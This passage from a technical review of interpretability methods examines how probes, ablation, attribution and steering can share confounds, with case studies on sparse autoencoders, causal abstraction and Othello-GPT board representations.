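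Patching the whole layer increased the preference for the correct name by 8%, while patching along the trained direction reduced it by 46.7%. Much of this direction, like h₁, had no effect on the layer's output. When Makelov and colleagues removed that part, the reduction fell to 13.5%. For a direction trained on the model's running total of layer outputs, the same correction only lowered the effect from 140.7% to 127.5%. They had other evidence that the model uses this second direction.

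Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these results as facts about how networks distribute information. They argue that the correction would also rule out good directions. In the toy network, h₃ is uncontroversially a good direction, and patching along it changes the output from 1 to 5. By their calculation, removing the part of h₃ that the output weights ignore lowers the patched output to 1.8.

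However, this figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires, the output is 5 again. Starting from the misleading direction also gives 5, because only one direction in the toy network's hidden layer affects the output and both corrections lead to it. The toy network is therefore too simple to show whether the correction works. Makelov and colleagues also acknowledge that rotating the toy network's hidden numbers can turn the misleading direction into the genuine one. In GPT-2, an equivalent rotation would have to mix activations from different components.

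Wu and colleagues make a better point about GPT-2 in their reply. The patch in the MLP layer made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a 46.7% reduction still matters because several components can contribute to one answer.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains why a trained direction can have a larger effect than the whole activation. If researchers split an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposite effect. In the GPT-2 layer, the trained direction reduced the preference for the correct name by 46.7%, while the whole layer increased it by 8%. If the approximation holds there,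 the rest of the layer must increase the preference by about 46.7 + 8 = 54.7%.

Training that rewards larger effects tends to find such parts. In a small Qwen model, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction for the sentiment of film reviews in the last activation before the output. Patching it moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire review. When they instead trained directions to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models, which is strong evidence that it came mainly from the training objective. Researchers who report the effect of a trained direction should therefore compare it with the effect of patching the whole activation.

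### When reading and writing directions correspond

Kiho Park, Yo Joong Choe and Victor Veitch worked out in 2024 how reading and writing directions can correspond at a language model's final layer. The model represents the text so far by a vector λ(x) and each possible next word by a vector γ(y). The probability of a word is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), as *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) sets out. A concept such as sentiment has a reading direction if the differences between the vectors of paired words, such as "bad" and "good", all point the same way. It has a writing direction if adding that direction to λ(x) changes the concept without changing unrelated ones.

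An invented example shows why these directions can differ. Suppose the reading direction is (1, 1) for sentiment and (1, −4) for formality. Adding (1, 1) to the text vector raises the log odds of a favourable word by 2, since (1, 1)·(1, 1) = 2, but it also lowers the log odds of a formal word by 3, since (1, 1)·(1, −4) = −3. Adding (1, 0.25) instead raises the log odds of a favourable word by 1.25 and leaves those of a formal word unchanged.

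Park, Choe and Veitch convert reading directions into writing directions using a "causal inner product", which treats concepts that can vary independently as perpendicular. In their main example, as described in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025), the writing direction is the reading direction multiplied by the inverse covariance of the vectors of words drawn at random from the vocabulary. If the two coordinates of these word vectors are uncorrelated and have variances 1 and 4, this turns (1, 1) into (1, 0.25), as the sentiment example requires.

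For the discriminant probe, the inverse covariance turned the writing direction into the reading direction. Here it turns the reading direction into the writing direction, because the covariance is that of word vectors instead of activations. The two rules give the same pair of directions if one covariance matrix is proportional to the inverse of the other, but this isn't guaranteed in a real model.

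*Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, says that the causal inner product unifies probing and steering, but a probe direction must still be converted before it can be used for steering. The correspondence between the two also concerns the final layer, while researchers usually probe and steer earlier ones, and it assumes that the concept has a consistent linear direction.

Whether two vectors count as the same direction can also depend on the units. In the example with variances 1 and 4, halving the second number makes both variances 1 and the average difference (1, 0.5). The probe then also points along (1, 0.5), so its cosine with the steering vector rises from .86 to 1, although the network hasn't changed. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.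 A claim that two directions match should therefore specify which changes of units are allowed.

### When a probe and a steering vector converge

A probe and a steering vector provide converging evidence if a rival explanation, such as length, could account for one positive result but not the other. This requires separate data for the two vectors, and the datasets should differ in the suspected confound. For example, a researcher could train the probe on reviews of equal length and make the steering vector from reviews in which the favourable ones are shorter. Steering should then make "good" more likely if the model responds to sentiment, but less likely if it responds only to length and treats long reviews as favourable.

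Simply holding back some of the data is less useful. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker set aside two groups of reviews before computing the directions. They used the first group to choose a direction between the probe and the difference in averages. This direction steered 27% to 56% better than the difference in averages on the second group, so chance was not a good explanation. But the probes had used up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts used the first 24 words followed by "Overall, the experience was". When they used the same prompts for probing and steering, the advantage disappeared in two models and fell to 31% in the third.

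Steering should also have a larger effect than random vectors with the same side effect. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards admitting that they didn't know the answer to factual questions. Among wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, steering increased these admissions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, while random vectors increased them by 7, 9 and 1 points.

On another measure, steering did no better than random vectors. For some questions, the main answer was wrong but at least one of five further attempts was correct. Steering corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these main answers, and random vectors corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Without the random vectors, a researcher might have concluded that steering helped the models recall facts.

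A random vector is a poor control for length because it probably encodes very little about length. A better control would be a vector made from long and short reviews with the same sentiment. If this vector raises the score of "good" as much as the sentiment vector does, the steering result doesn't favour sentiment over length as an explanation.

Researchers should also commit to their predictions before they see the results, specifying the layer, the steering strength, the output measure and the smallest effect that counts. Otherwise they can try many combinations and report one in which the probe and the steering vector happen to agree. Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance that an intermediate direction must steer at least 10% better than the difference between averages. For truthfulness, their best result was a 9.6% improvement, which they counted as a failure.

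## What all four methods can share: prompts, labels, units and output measures

Using separate datasets for a probe and a steering vector removes only one reason they might agree. A researcher could still apply probes, ablation, attribution and steering to reviews from the same website, look for sentiment in the same learned features, and judge three of the four methods by the same output score. A mistake in any of these choices could make several methods succeed or fail together.

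### Prompts

A probe that works on one kind of prompt may do much worse on another. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think*, Hong, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models' written reasoning matches how they reach their answers. In one task, they added a misleading hint to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that the answer is probably D. They trained a probe on the activations of the model Qwen3-8B to detect whether the hint had influenced its answer.

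The probe had an F1 score of .920 (1 is perfect) on outputs like those in its training data. The score fell to .775 when the model wrote a long chain of reasoning before answering. A new probe trained on these longer outputs reached .894, so most of the information was still there, but the original probe had relied partly on the shorter format. If a researcher had added ablation and steering but tested only short outputs, all three methods could have supported a claim that fails on long ones.

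### Labels

Hong and colleagues used two tools for each of their three tasks and measured how often the tools agreed. For the hints, the second tool checked whether the model had switched to the hinted answer. It agreed with the probe on 93% to 96% of samples, but Hong and colleagues had also used this check to label the probe's training data. They point out that the two tools are therefore not independent, and the figure shows only how well the probe reproduces its training labels. For example, if any mention of the letter D makes the model more likely to choose D, both tools would count a switch to D as trust in the hint.

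Another task used two-step questions, such as "Who is the mother of the spouse of Hailey Bieber?" A model might retrieve Justin Bieber first, or it might retrieve the final answer directly. The first tool was a probe for the intermediate name in the activations. The second, the Tuned Lens, translates activations from any layer into scores for possible next words. It is trained without labels from the task, so it is more independent of the probe.

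The probe and the Tuned Lens agreed on 86% to 92% of samples. But Hong and colleagues report that only 11% to 21% of samples were positive according to the probe, so most of the agreement came from samples where neither tool found the name. If two unrelated labels are each positive with probability p, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

For p = .15, this is .0225 + .7225 = .745, so two independent tools would agree on 74.5% of samples by chance.

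Suppose each tool finds the name in 150 of 1,000 questions. Unrelated tools would both find it in about 22 of them. Agreement of 86% means that they both find it in 80, and agreement of 92% means 110. The tools therefore do agree much more than chance predicts, but at the lower figure the Tuned Lens misses almost half of the names that the probe finds. (The study's main results imply a positive rate of about 30% for the Llama model, for which chance agreement would be 58%.)

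Both tools were also applied to the same words in the same prompts, and both tested for the first token of the name. If that token is "Justin", neither tool can show whether the model represented Justin Bieber or Justin Timberlake.

The third task was two-digit multiplication. Hong and colleagues changed a number in the model's written working and checked whether its final sum changed to match. They compared this test with a measure of how strongly the model attended to its working, and the two agreed on 65% to 78% of samples. The methods were not fully independent, because the researchers used the intervention's results to choose which attention heads to measure, but they seem more different, since one intervenes and the other only observes. Agreement was lowest, at 65%, for Qwen3-8B, whose sum followed the altered number in about 66% of samples. An unrelated label that was positive equally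 often would have agreed with the test on 55%.

Another check in the study is more informative than these agreement rates. The multiplication probe was meant to detect whether the model had added up the numbers in its working, but it might have detected only whether the answer was correct. Hong and colleagues compared the probe's scores on wrong answers that came from the working with its scores on correct answers that the model had recalled directly. The wrong answers scored higher on average, .585 against .340 for Qwen3-8B and .595 against .496 for Gemma-2-9B. This is good evidence that correctness does not fully explain the scores, although the gap for Gemma is fairly small.

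### Units

Researchers often describe activations in terms of features learned by a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network with two parts. The encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature values z, most of which are zero. The decoder multiplies each value by that feature's direction and adds the results to produce a reconstruction ĥ. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises the use of many features at once. The learned directions are called a dictionary. A researcher can read a feature's value like a probe's output, set it to zero, calculate its attribution score, or steer along its direction. All four methods then depend on the dictionary dividing the activations sensibly.

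Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, describe a 2025 experiment in which Patrick Leask and colleagues trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and inserted features from a larger one into a smaller one. About a third of the larger autoencoder's features were absent from the smaller one. The group also found that features from larger autoencoders could be broken down into combinations of features from smaller ones. The size of an autoencoder's dictionary therefore partly determines which features a researcher will find.

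Suppose a small dictionary has a single feature for praise of a drama, while a larger one has separate features for praise and drama. The small dictionary's feature is active on favourable reviews of dramas, removing it makes "good" less likely, its attribution score is high, and steering with it makes "good" more likely. All four results would support calling it a sentiment feature, but none would show that it also represents genre. Repeating the tests with a different dictionary, or with a direction derived from labelled reviews, could reveal the mistake.

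A claim about several features together may be safer than a claim about one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that individual features can differ between independently trained autoencoders while the space the features cover stays much the same. In an example it gives from neuroscience, researchers could still read details of a task from the activity of many neurons in the prefrontal cortex after leaving out every neuron that responded selectively to those details. Researchers who applied several methods to the selective neurons alone would have missed this.

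### Geometry

Activations from unrelated texts often point in nearly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports average cosines of .86 to .99 between random activations in the layers examined. Even a cosine of .99 between the activations for two reviews is therefore weak evidence that the model treats the reviews as similar.

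A steering vector made from the difference between two groups' average activations leaves out whatever the groups have in common, while zero ablation removes that common part too.

Holmström and colleagues compared four metrics of how far models use the same representations for different languages. They tested 21 models and found that anisotropy explained much of the disagreement between the metrics. One metric keeps only the directions that account for 98% of the variance, then measures how often a token from one language looks more typical of another. In every model that scored high on this metric, the first step had kept just two directions.

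The researchers then trained probes to identify which of ten languages a text was in. In the layers with high scores, the probes did no better than chance on the directions the metric had kept, but they were 96% to 99% accurate on the directions it had discarded. The languages seemed mixed together because the metric had discarded the information that separated them.

The same metric also failed to detect sharing. It gave a score of .03 to both XGLM-4.5B, a multilingual model, and OPT-6.7B, which was trained mostly on English. But when Holmström and colleagues trained the models on tasks in English and tested them in other languages, XGLM scored .55 and OPT .41. Another metric, which compares each token with its nearest neighbours in the full space, gave XGLM .44 and OPT .15. Across all 21 models, this second metric correlated at .90 with performance in other languages, compared with .52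 for the metric that discards directions.

These correlations come from only five families of models and may have other causes. The probe results are stronger evidence, because they show where the missing information was. Reducing activations to their main directions before applying several methods could make all of them miss the same concept.

### A common mathematical form

Methods can also depend on the same assumption about how activations are built. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, derive linear probes, activation patching, sparse autoencoders and additive analogies from one such assumption. An additive analogy uses the difference between two activations to predict another. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen".

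They propose that networks use tensor product representations, which combine each piece of content (a filler) with its place in a structure (a role). Simply adding a vector for each word would give the same total for "the actor will see the chef" and "the chef will see the actor". A tensor product representation avoids this by multiplying every number in the filler's vector f by every number in the role's vector r, and then adding the results for all the pairs:

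h = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b.

The symbol ⊗ stands for this multiplication, while W and b convert the total into the network's own activation.

In the simplest case, we ignore the verb, and four numbers could stand for actor as subject, chef as subject, actor as object and chef as object. The two sentences are then (1, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1, 0). A probe for the subject reads the first two numbers. Patching the subject from "actor" to "chef" adds (−1, 1, 0, 0), and an additive analogy uses the same difference in another sentence. A sparse autoencoder would ideally find one feature for each of the four numbers. Real networks spread this information over many numbers, so a probe also has to undo W.

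Zhang and McCoy fitted the formula to activations from six models, using simple subject-verb-object sentences. The formula explained more than 60% of the variance in the three language models and more than 90% in the three models designed to represent whole texts. They then used it to construct patches for the language models. The effects of these patches correlated at .9998 or higher with those of ordinary patches across layers and word positions.

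This is good evidence that the formula captures the difference between two activations. But it adds little evidence that the model uses the subject, because both patches put nearly the same vector in the same place and depend on the same later layers. Similarly, if activations are additive, a successful probe makes a successful analogy less surprising. A patch adds more to the probe's result than an analogy does, because the patch's effect also depends on what the later layers do.

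Causal abstraction is a broader framework that covers patching, ablation and steering. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, use it to compare a network with a simpler causal model whose variables people can understand. In the film-review example, the simpler model might have variables for the review, its sentiment and the next word. Each change to the network should correspond to a change in the simpler model:

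- Patching corresponds to giving a variable the value it would have for another input. If the researcher patches sentiment from an unfavourable review, the simpler model predicts "bad".
- Ablation corresponds to a variable that records only whether the researcher has removed the concept. It can show that the network uses sentiment, but not how it represents favourable and unfavourable reviews differently.
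- Steering corresponds to pushing a variable, possibly to a value that no input would produce. Successful patching implies some ability to control the network, but successful steering does not imply that patching will work, as h₂ in the earlier toy network shows.

Integrated gradients also fit the framework. If the replacement is the activation from another input, the scores for all the numbers in the original activation add up to the exact effect of patching that activation.

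The framework therefore explains why these methods can disagree and which choices they share. For each method, researchers must choose the simpler model, the inputs, a measure of how similar two outcomes are, and a way to average the results. If the simpler model has a variable for sentiment but none for genre, researchers may never run the experiment that would separate the two.

### The output measure

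In the film-review example, ablation, attribution and steering all use the same output measure, the probability of "good" minus the probability of "bad". Suppose these probabilities are .7 and .1 before an ablation, for a score of .6. An ablation that removes sentiment might leave both at .4, while one that stops the model from completing the sentence might leave both near 0. The score is about 0 in both cases, but the sum of the two probabilities is .8 in the first and near 0 in the second, so recording the sum as well would distinguish them.

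The scale used to measure the output also matters. A word's probability falls by .02 whether it goes from .99 to .97 or from .50 to .48, but on a scale of log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), the first fall is about 1.12 and the second about .08. A component can therefore seem important on one scale and not on the other, and attribution will reproduce the mistake if it uses the same scale as ablation. Probes avoid this problem because they don't use the output, unless researchers label the training examples by the model's own answers, as Hong and colleagues did with the hints.

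Networks with the same perfect score on an output measure can still differ internally. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 small networks to track whether a sequence of zeros and ones contained an odd or even number of ones. All reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then replaced the values of sets of internal units with their values from another sequence, and looked for the smallest set that made the network give the other sequence's answer more than 90% of the time. The smallest such set contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

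The 90% threshold is another choice. He and colleagues also studied five language models that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets their random starting point. At one threshold, each model needed two attention heads to carry the answer to an indirect-object task, but at 95% some needed three. Two methods may therefore agree on the size of a circuit because they use the same threshold.

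### Erasing what a probe finds

Researchers can pair a probe with an ablation by using the probe to decide what to remove. They train a linear probe w for a concept and remove the part of each activation that lies along its direction:

h′ = h − [(w·h) / (w·w)] w.

In iterative nullspace projection, researchers then train another probe on what is left, remove its direction too, and continue until new probes fail. (*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that causal abstraction can also describe this method.) Amnesic probing uses this erasure to test whether the model needs the concept. If a probe can read a concept but erasing it leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, the model may not have been using that information. Hu and colleagues cite research by Yanai Elazar and others that found such a gap between how accurately a probe reads information and how much that information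 matters to the model.

The pair can therefore eliminate an important rival explanation, but the ablation inherits the probe's mistakes. In the earlier example in which favourable reviews were also longer, the probe pointed along (1, 0.25, 2), where the third number tracks length. Erasing that direction changes the difference between the average favourable and unfavourable activations as follows:

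| Number | Difference before erasure | After erasure | After erasure with a probe trained on reviews of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, first number | 1 | −.04 | −.18 |
| Sentiment, second number | 1 | .74 | .71 |
| Length | 2 | −.07 | 0 (already 0 before erasure) |

In the original data, erasure removes almost all the difference in length but leaves most of the difference in the second sentiment number. The result therefore can't settle whether the model uses sentiment, because if "good" becomes less likely, the model may have been using length, and if nothing changes, it may still be using the second sentiment number.

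Matching the lengths of the reviews solves the first problem. One more round of erasure would solve the second in this small example, because only two numbers track sentiment. But in an activation with thousands of numbers, each new probe learns whatever still separates the two groups, which may be genre or vocabulary. Marc Canby and colleagues (2024), cited by Lin and Liu, describe this as a conflict between completeness (removing all information about a concept) and selectivity (leaving other information alone).

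Geiger and colleagues' standard for success requires selectivity, meaning that the model should lose the ability that depends on the concept and keep its other abilities. Removing random directions can help show whether the ablation caused general damage, but random directions are a poor control for length, as they are in steering.

A null result can also be misread. In the toy network, erasing h₁ has no effect, although a probe can read the input x from it. This doesn't show that the network ignores x, because the network uses the copy of x in h₃.

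### Stating what the methods assume

Shared confounds are easier to find if papers state the conditions their conclusions depend on, which Lin and Liu call identification assumptions. For activation patching, one assumption is that the patch doesn't activate a normally inactive pathway. For probes paired with ablation, another is that the ablation removes the whole concept.

Lin and Liu report that none of 30 interpretability papers had a dedicated section on such assumptions. The two coders saw only each paper's title, abstract and basic details, so they could not have ruled out such a section in the main text. They also agreed on only 57% of their judgments about how fully each paper disclosed its assumptions. In another audit, one person searched the main texts of ten papers and found no dedicated section, though six papers discussed some of their assumptions. Lin and Liu chose those ten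 deliberately, so the result can't show how common such discussion is. The audits are fair evidence that papers rarely give these assumptions their own section, but they only weakly support the claim that researchers ignore them.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a different paper with the same short title, propose matching each claim to the kind of evidence behind it. They distinguish three levels:

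- An association, such as a probe's ability to predict refusals from a model's activations.
- The effect of an intervention, such as a change in how often the model refuses after ablation or steering.
- A counterfactual, such as the claim that the model would have refused one particular request if a certain activation had been different.

Evidence at one level does not by itself justify a claim at a higher level. A second probe may confirm an association, but it can't show the effect of an intervention. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that readers could read about half as claiming more than the evidence supports. Many of these judgments depended on verbs such as "encodes", which researchers may use loosely, so the figure measures ambiguous wording more than mistaken conclusions.

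Hu and colleagues instead propose that researchers ask, in order, whether they have chosen the right units, whether the network uses the information, what each part does with it, how the parts work together, and what stays the same in other networks or conditions. They propose also asking at each stage how much the answer depends on the measurement.

In one of their examples, two interventions together support a conclusion that neither supports alone. A mouse's brain has an area in each hemisphere that helps it prepare a movement. When experimenters briefly silenced this area in one hemisphere, its activity quickly returned to the pattern for the planned movement. When they silenced it in both, the pattern did not return before the mouse had to move. The first result alone might have suggested that the area was unimportant. Together, the results suggest that either hemisphere can maintain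 the plan and restore it in the other.

He and colleagues calculate when further experiments can help at all. They define D* as the average information per trial that separates the true mechanism from the closest mechanism that would make the claim false, under the best allocation of trials. To establish a claim with an error rate of at most α, a procedure that is sure to reach the conclusion eventually needs on average at least

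log(1/α) / D*

trials. If D* is 0, no number of trials is enough. One of their examples compares two networks whose inputs and outputs have identical probabilities, so experiments on these alone can never tell them apart. Recording one internal unit provides odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

### The six pairs

Three of the pairs share part of their mathematics. Attribution patching is a first-order estimate of an ablation or patching effect. A probe and a steering vector built from the same examples partly agree by construction. Attribution can also predict the effect of steering, because a small push along a direction changes the output by approximately the gradient times the push.

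The amount that agreement adds depends on how likely the shared confound is, so the same pair can be strong evidence in one study and weak evidence in another. The table describes common practice:

| Pair | What the two usually share | A rival explanation the pair can eliminate | What would make it more independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe and ablation | Prompts and labels, and the direction itself in probe-guided erasure | The probe reads information that the network doesn't use | Choose what to remove without using the probe, and match the prompts for suspected confounds |
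| Probe and attribution | Prompts, labels and often the layer or dictionary | The probe reads a direction that has no effect on the output | Use separate prompts, and calculate attribution before choosing the probe's layer |
| Probe and steering | Labelled examples, which guarantee some similarity between the directions | The direction separates the examples, but later layers ignore it | Use separate datasets in which the suspected confound has opposite relations to the concept |
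| Ablation and attribution | Prompts, units, replacement and output measure | The ablation effect comes only from a sudden breakdown far from the normal activation | Change the replacement and output measure, and study the weights |
| Ablation and steering | Prompts, output measure and often the direction | Steering works only by creating a signal that the network doesn't normally use | Find the direction and the part to remove from different data, and measure different outputs |
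| Attribution and steering | Gradient-based predictions of the same output, and often the direction | The attribution score holds only for very small changes | Choose the steering direction without gradients, and judge its effect on freely written text |

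## Two constructs tested by several methods: board positions and truth

Researchers have applied most of these tests to the claim that a network trained on the board game Othello represents the positions of the discs, and to the claim that language models represent whether a statement is true. Researchers can calculate the correct Othello board after every move from the rules, so they can check their results exactly. The claim about truth is harder to test because true statements tend to differ from false ones in other ways too.

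### Four rival explanations for legal moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal can therefore depend on discs far away, and a disc may change colour many times.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network of the kind used for language to predict the next move in games of Othello. Each token names a square, and the network receives neither the rules nor the board. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. A second network, trained on championship games, made illegal predictions 5.17% of the time.

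Li and colleagues proposed that the network, which they named Othello-GPT, represents the state of every square and uses it to predict moves. Other explanations could account for some of the evidence:

- The network has memorised games.
- The probe works out the board for itself, from traces of earlier moves in the activations.
- The network represents the board but doesn't use it.
- The network tracks which moves are legal, but not the state of each square.

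To test the first explanation, they removed every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves. A network trained on the remaining games still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time, so memorised games can't explain its performance.

They then trained linear probes, and nonlinear ones with a layer of hidden units, to classify each square as empty, black or white. These are the lowest error rates in any layer:

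| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Guessing that every square is empty gives an error rate of about 47%. Probes on the untrained network do better because even random weights preserve some information about earlier moves. If the nonlinear probe could work out the board from this information, it should have done well on the untrained network too, but its error rate there was 15 times as high as on the trained network. This is strong evidence against the second explanation, though not quite conclusive, because training could also make the list of moves easier for a probe to read.

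The probe results also count against the fourth explanation. Many different boards allow the same legal moves, so a network that tracked only legal moves would not contain enough information to identify what is on almost every square.

To test the third explanation, Li and colleagues altered the represented board. They chose a square, adjusted the activations until the nonlinear probe reported a different state for it, and let the network continue. They then compared the altered board's N legal moves with the network's N most probable moves. Each mistake counts as two errors, one for the illegal move included and one for the legal move left out. The network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when compared with the altered board. After the intervention, the average was 0.12, or about one mistake for every 17 boards. For altered boards that no legal game could produce, the average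 fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

This is better evidence than most steering effects provide. The probe determined how the activations changed, so the two methods are not independent. But the test of success was the rules of Othello, which allow only a particular set of moves on each board. A change that merely disturbed the network would rarely produce that set. The impossible boards also make it unlikely that the network was retrieving memorised moves for a familiar position.

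Li and colleagues used the same intervention for attribution. For a predicted move, they altered each square in turn and scored it by how much the move's probability fell. In the network trained on random games, almost all the high-scoring squares were ones that made the move legal. In the championship network, many other squares also scored high, which makes sense if it had learned to predict good moves as well as legal ones. The low scores for irrelevant squares are evidence of discriminant validity. However, the scores depend on the same probe and the same changes to activations as the intervention results, so they can't independently confirm those results.

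### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had performed poorly because of how the discs were labelled. When they relabelled each disc as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it was, the best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75% to 99.6%. The earlier results were therefore not evidence that the network represented the board nonlinearly, as they had seemed to be.

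For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. The disc's colour is then m × t, where 1 means black and −1 means white. A linear probe can't compute the colour from m and t because it can only take a weighted sum of its inputs, and no weighted sum of m and t gives their product.

The probe can still recognise empty squares, which make up about 53% of all squares. If it recognised all of these and guessed the colour of every disc, it would be right about 53 + 47/2 = 76.5% of the time, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured. Cheng and Pachella had warned of the same mistake in choosing dimensions for perception experiments.

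With the new labels, Nanda and colleagues could alter the model's representation of the board by adding a probe's direction to the activations. This reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when they flipped a disc, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased one. They had to change the activations at several layers for this to work, perhaps because later layers otherwise restored the original board from information the intervention had not changed.

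Two other results depend less on the interventions. Some attention heads take information only from one player's earlier moves, and they switch between odd and even moves as the turn changes. This fits a board represented as "mine" and "yours" much better than one represented as black and white.

For the second result, Nanda and colleagues used the weights to calculate what the first attention layer writes into the activations after a move on a given square, and compared it with the probe's direction for "empty". The average cosine over 60 squares was −.86, so the directions were nearly opposite. The calculation still uses the probe, but it doesn't require games, replacement values or an output measure.

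### Local rules and a change of order

The interventions show that the network uses the board state, but not how it calculates that state. Nanda and colleagues expected the correct board to appear in an earlier layer than the correct legal moves, but from about the middle of the game they often found the reverse. As the board fills up, a larger share of the empty squares tends to be legal moves, so the network may be able to rely on simpler cues.

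But the network still used the board late in the game. Altering a square after move 30 reduced the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. It therefore seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves, much like the language models with backup components.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, looked for the rules that individual neurons follow. They describe an earlier example, a neuron that responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and then updates the model's representation of B4, C4 and D4. To find more such neurons, they fitted short decision trees to predict each neuron's activation from the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

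Singh and colleagues then checked the rules by ablation. They picked a pattern that makes a move legal, such as a particular diagonal, and set the neurons for that pattern to zero. On squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made it legal. When a different pattern made the same move legal, this happened in only 0.76% of positions. The average drop in probability, though, was only twice as large in the first case (.062 against .031). The neurons are fairly specific to their patterns, but other parts of the network must help to predict the same moves.

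Such local rules are an alternative to a single general procedure for updating the board. Researchers sometimes present them as an alternative to a model of the board, which is a different claim. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats the game as a process that updates the board after each move, together with a rule about which moves are legal. A large collection of local rules could carry out that process one small area at a time. Singh and colleagues also found that trees fitted to the board decoded by the probes worked about as well as trees fitted to the true board.

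### When two games reach the same board

A network that relies on the board should treat two games alike if they reach the same position through different moves. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this using only the network's predictions. They generated continuations of one game, and the network failed if it gave any move in them a probability of 1% or less after the other game.

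The network trained on random games scored .98 out of 1, and the championship network scored .00. Vafa and colleagues also replaced 10% of the moves with other legal ones chosen at random. The random-games network then completed 97% of games legally, and the championship network completed 5%.

The championship network was trained on games by expert players, who may choose different moves in the same position depending on how they reached it. This could explain some of its failures on the first test, but not the illegal moves on the second. The nonlinear probe still classified more than 90% of squares correctly from this network, so a probe can do fairly well on a network whose behaviour is inconsistent with the board. Nanda and colleagues studied the network trained on random games, which passed both tests.

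Vafa, Chang and colleagues (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025) tested whether training on Othello moves helps a network use the board for other tasks. They gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network a little further on 100 labelled examples, and collected its predictions for other games. They repeated this 100 times with new labels. If the network generalises from the board, games that reach the same board should get the same prediction, and different boards should often get different ones.

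On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) trained on Othello moves scored .70 for treating the same board alike and .62 for telling different boards apart. A network with no training on Othello moves scored .71 and .84. Boards with the same legal moves were the hardest to tell apart. The trained transformer scored .46 on these and .63 on boards with different legal moves. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks generalise from the set of legal moves instead of the board.

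This makes the fourth rival explanation plausible again, but a network needs more than a representation of the board to do well on the test. If changing one square alters the activations only slightly, a network trained on 100 examples will tend to give similar boards the same label, even if it represents every square. Boards with the same legal moves may also have more discs in common, which could explain part of the gap.

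Vafa and colleagues' own transfer results are evidence that the transformer represents the board. Training on moves raised its accuracy from 75% to 96% at judging which colour had more discs, and from 86% to 97% at judging whether black had more discs in the top or bottom half. Legal moves alone seem unlikely to provide enough information for these judgements.

In a reply titled *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) tried to avoid probes. They trained seven language models on Othello and learned mappings from one model's activations to another's. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models without labelled pairs, and consider this stronger evidence than the earlier probes provided. However, they compared the final layers, which the models use to predict the next move. Models that predict the same legal moves could have similar final layers whether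 or not they represent the board.

*MetaOthello* (2026) provides a better test of independence. It studied networks trained on more than one version of the rules, and used a probe from the classic game to alter boards in a variant. This worked about as well as using the variant's own probe, even though the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. Because the direction and the test came from different games, it is less likely that both depended on a peculiarity of the same data. The result also shows that a moderate cosine similarity between two directions is weak evidence that a network uses them differently.

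Work on the rules themselves has not yet got this far. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that linear probes can distinguish legal from illegal moves and separate three kinds of violation: moving to an occupied square, failing to trap any discs, and playing out of turn. They also detected illegal moves without labels by measuring how far the activations moved between turns, with an AUROC of about .68.

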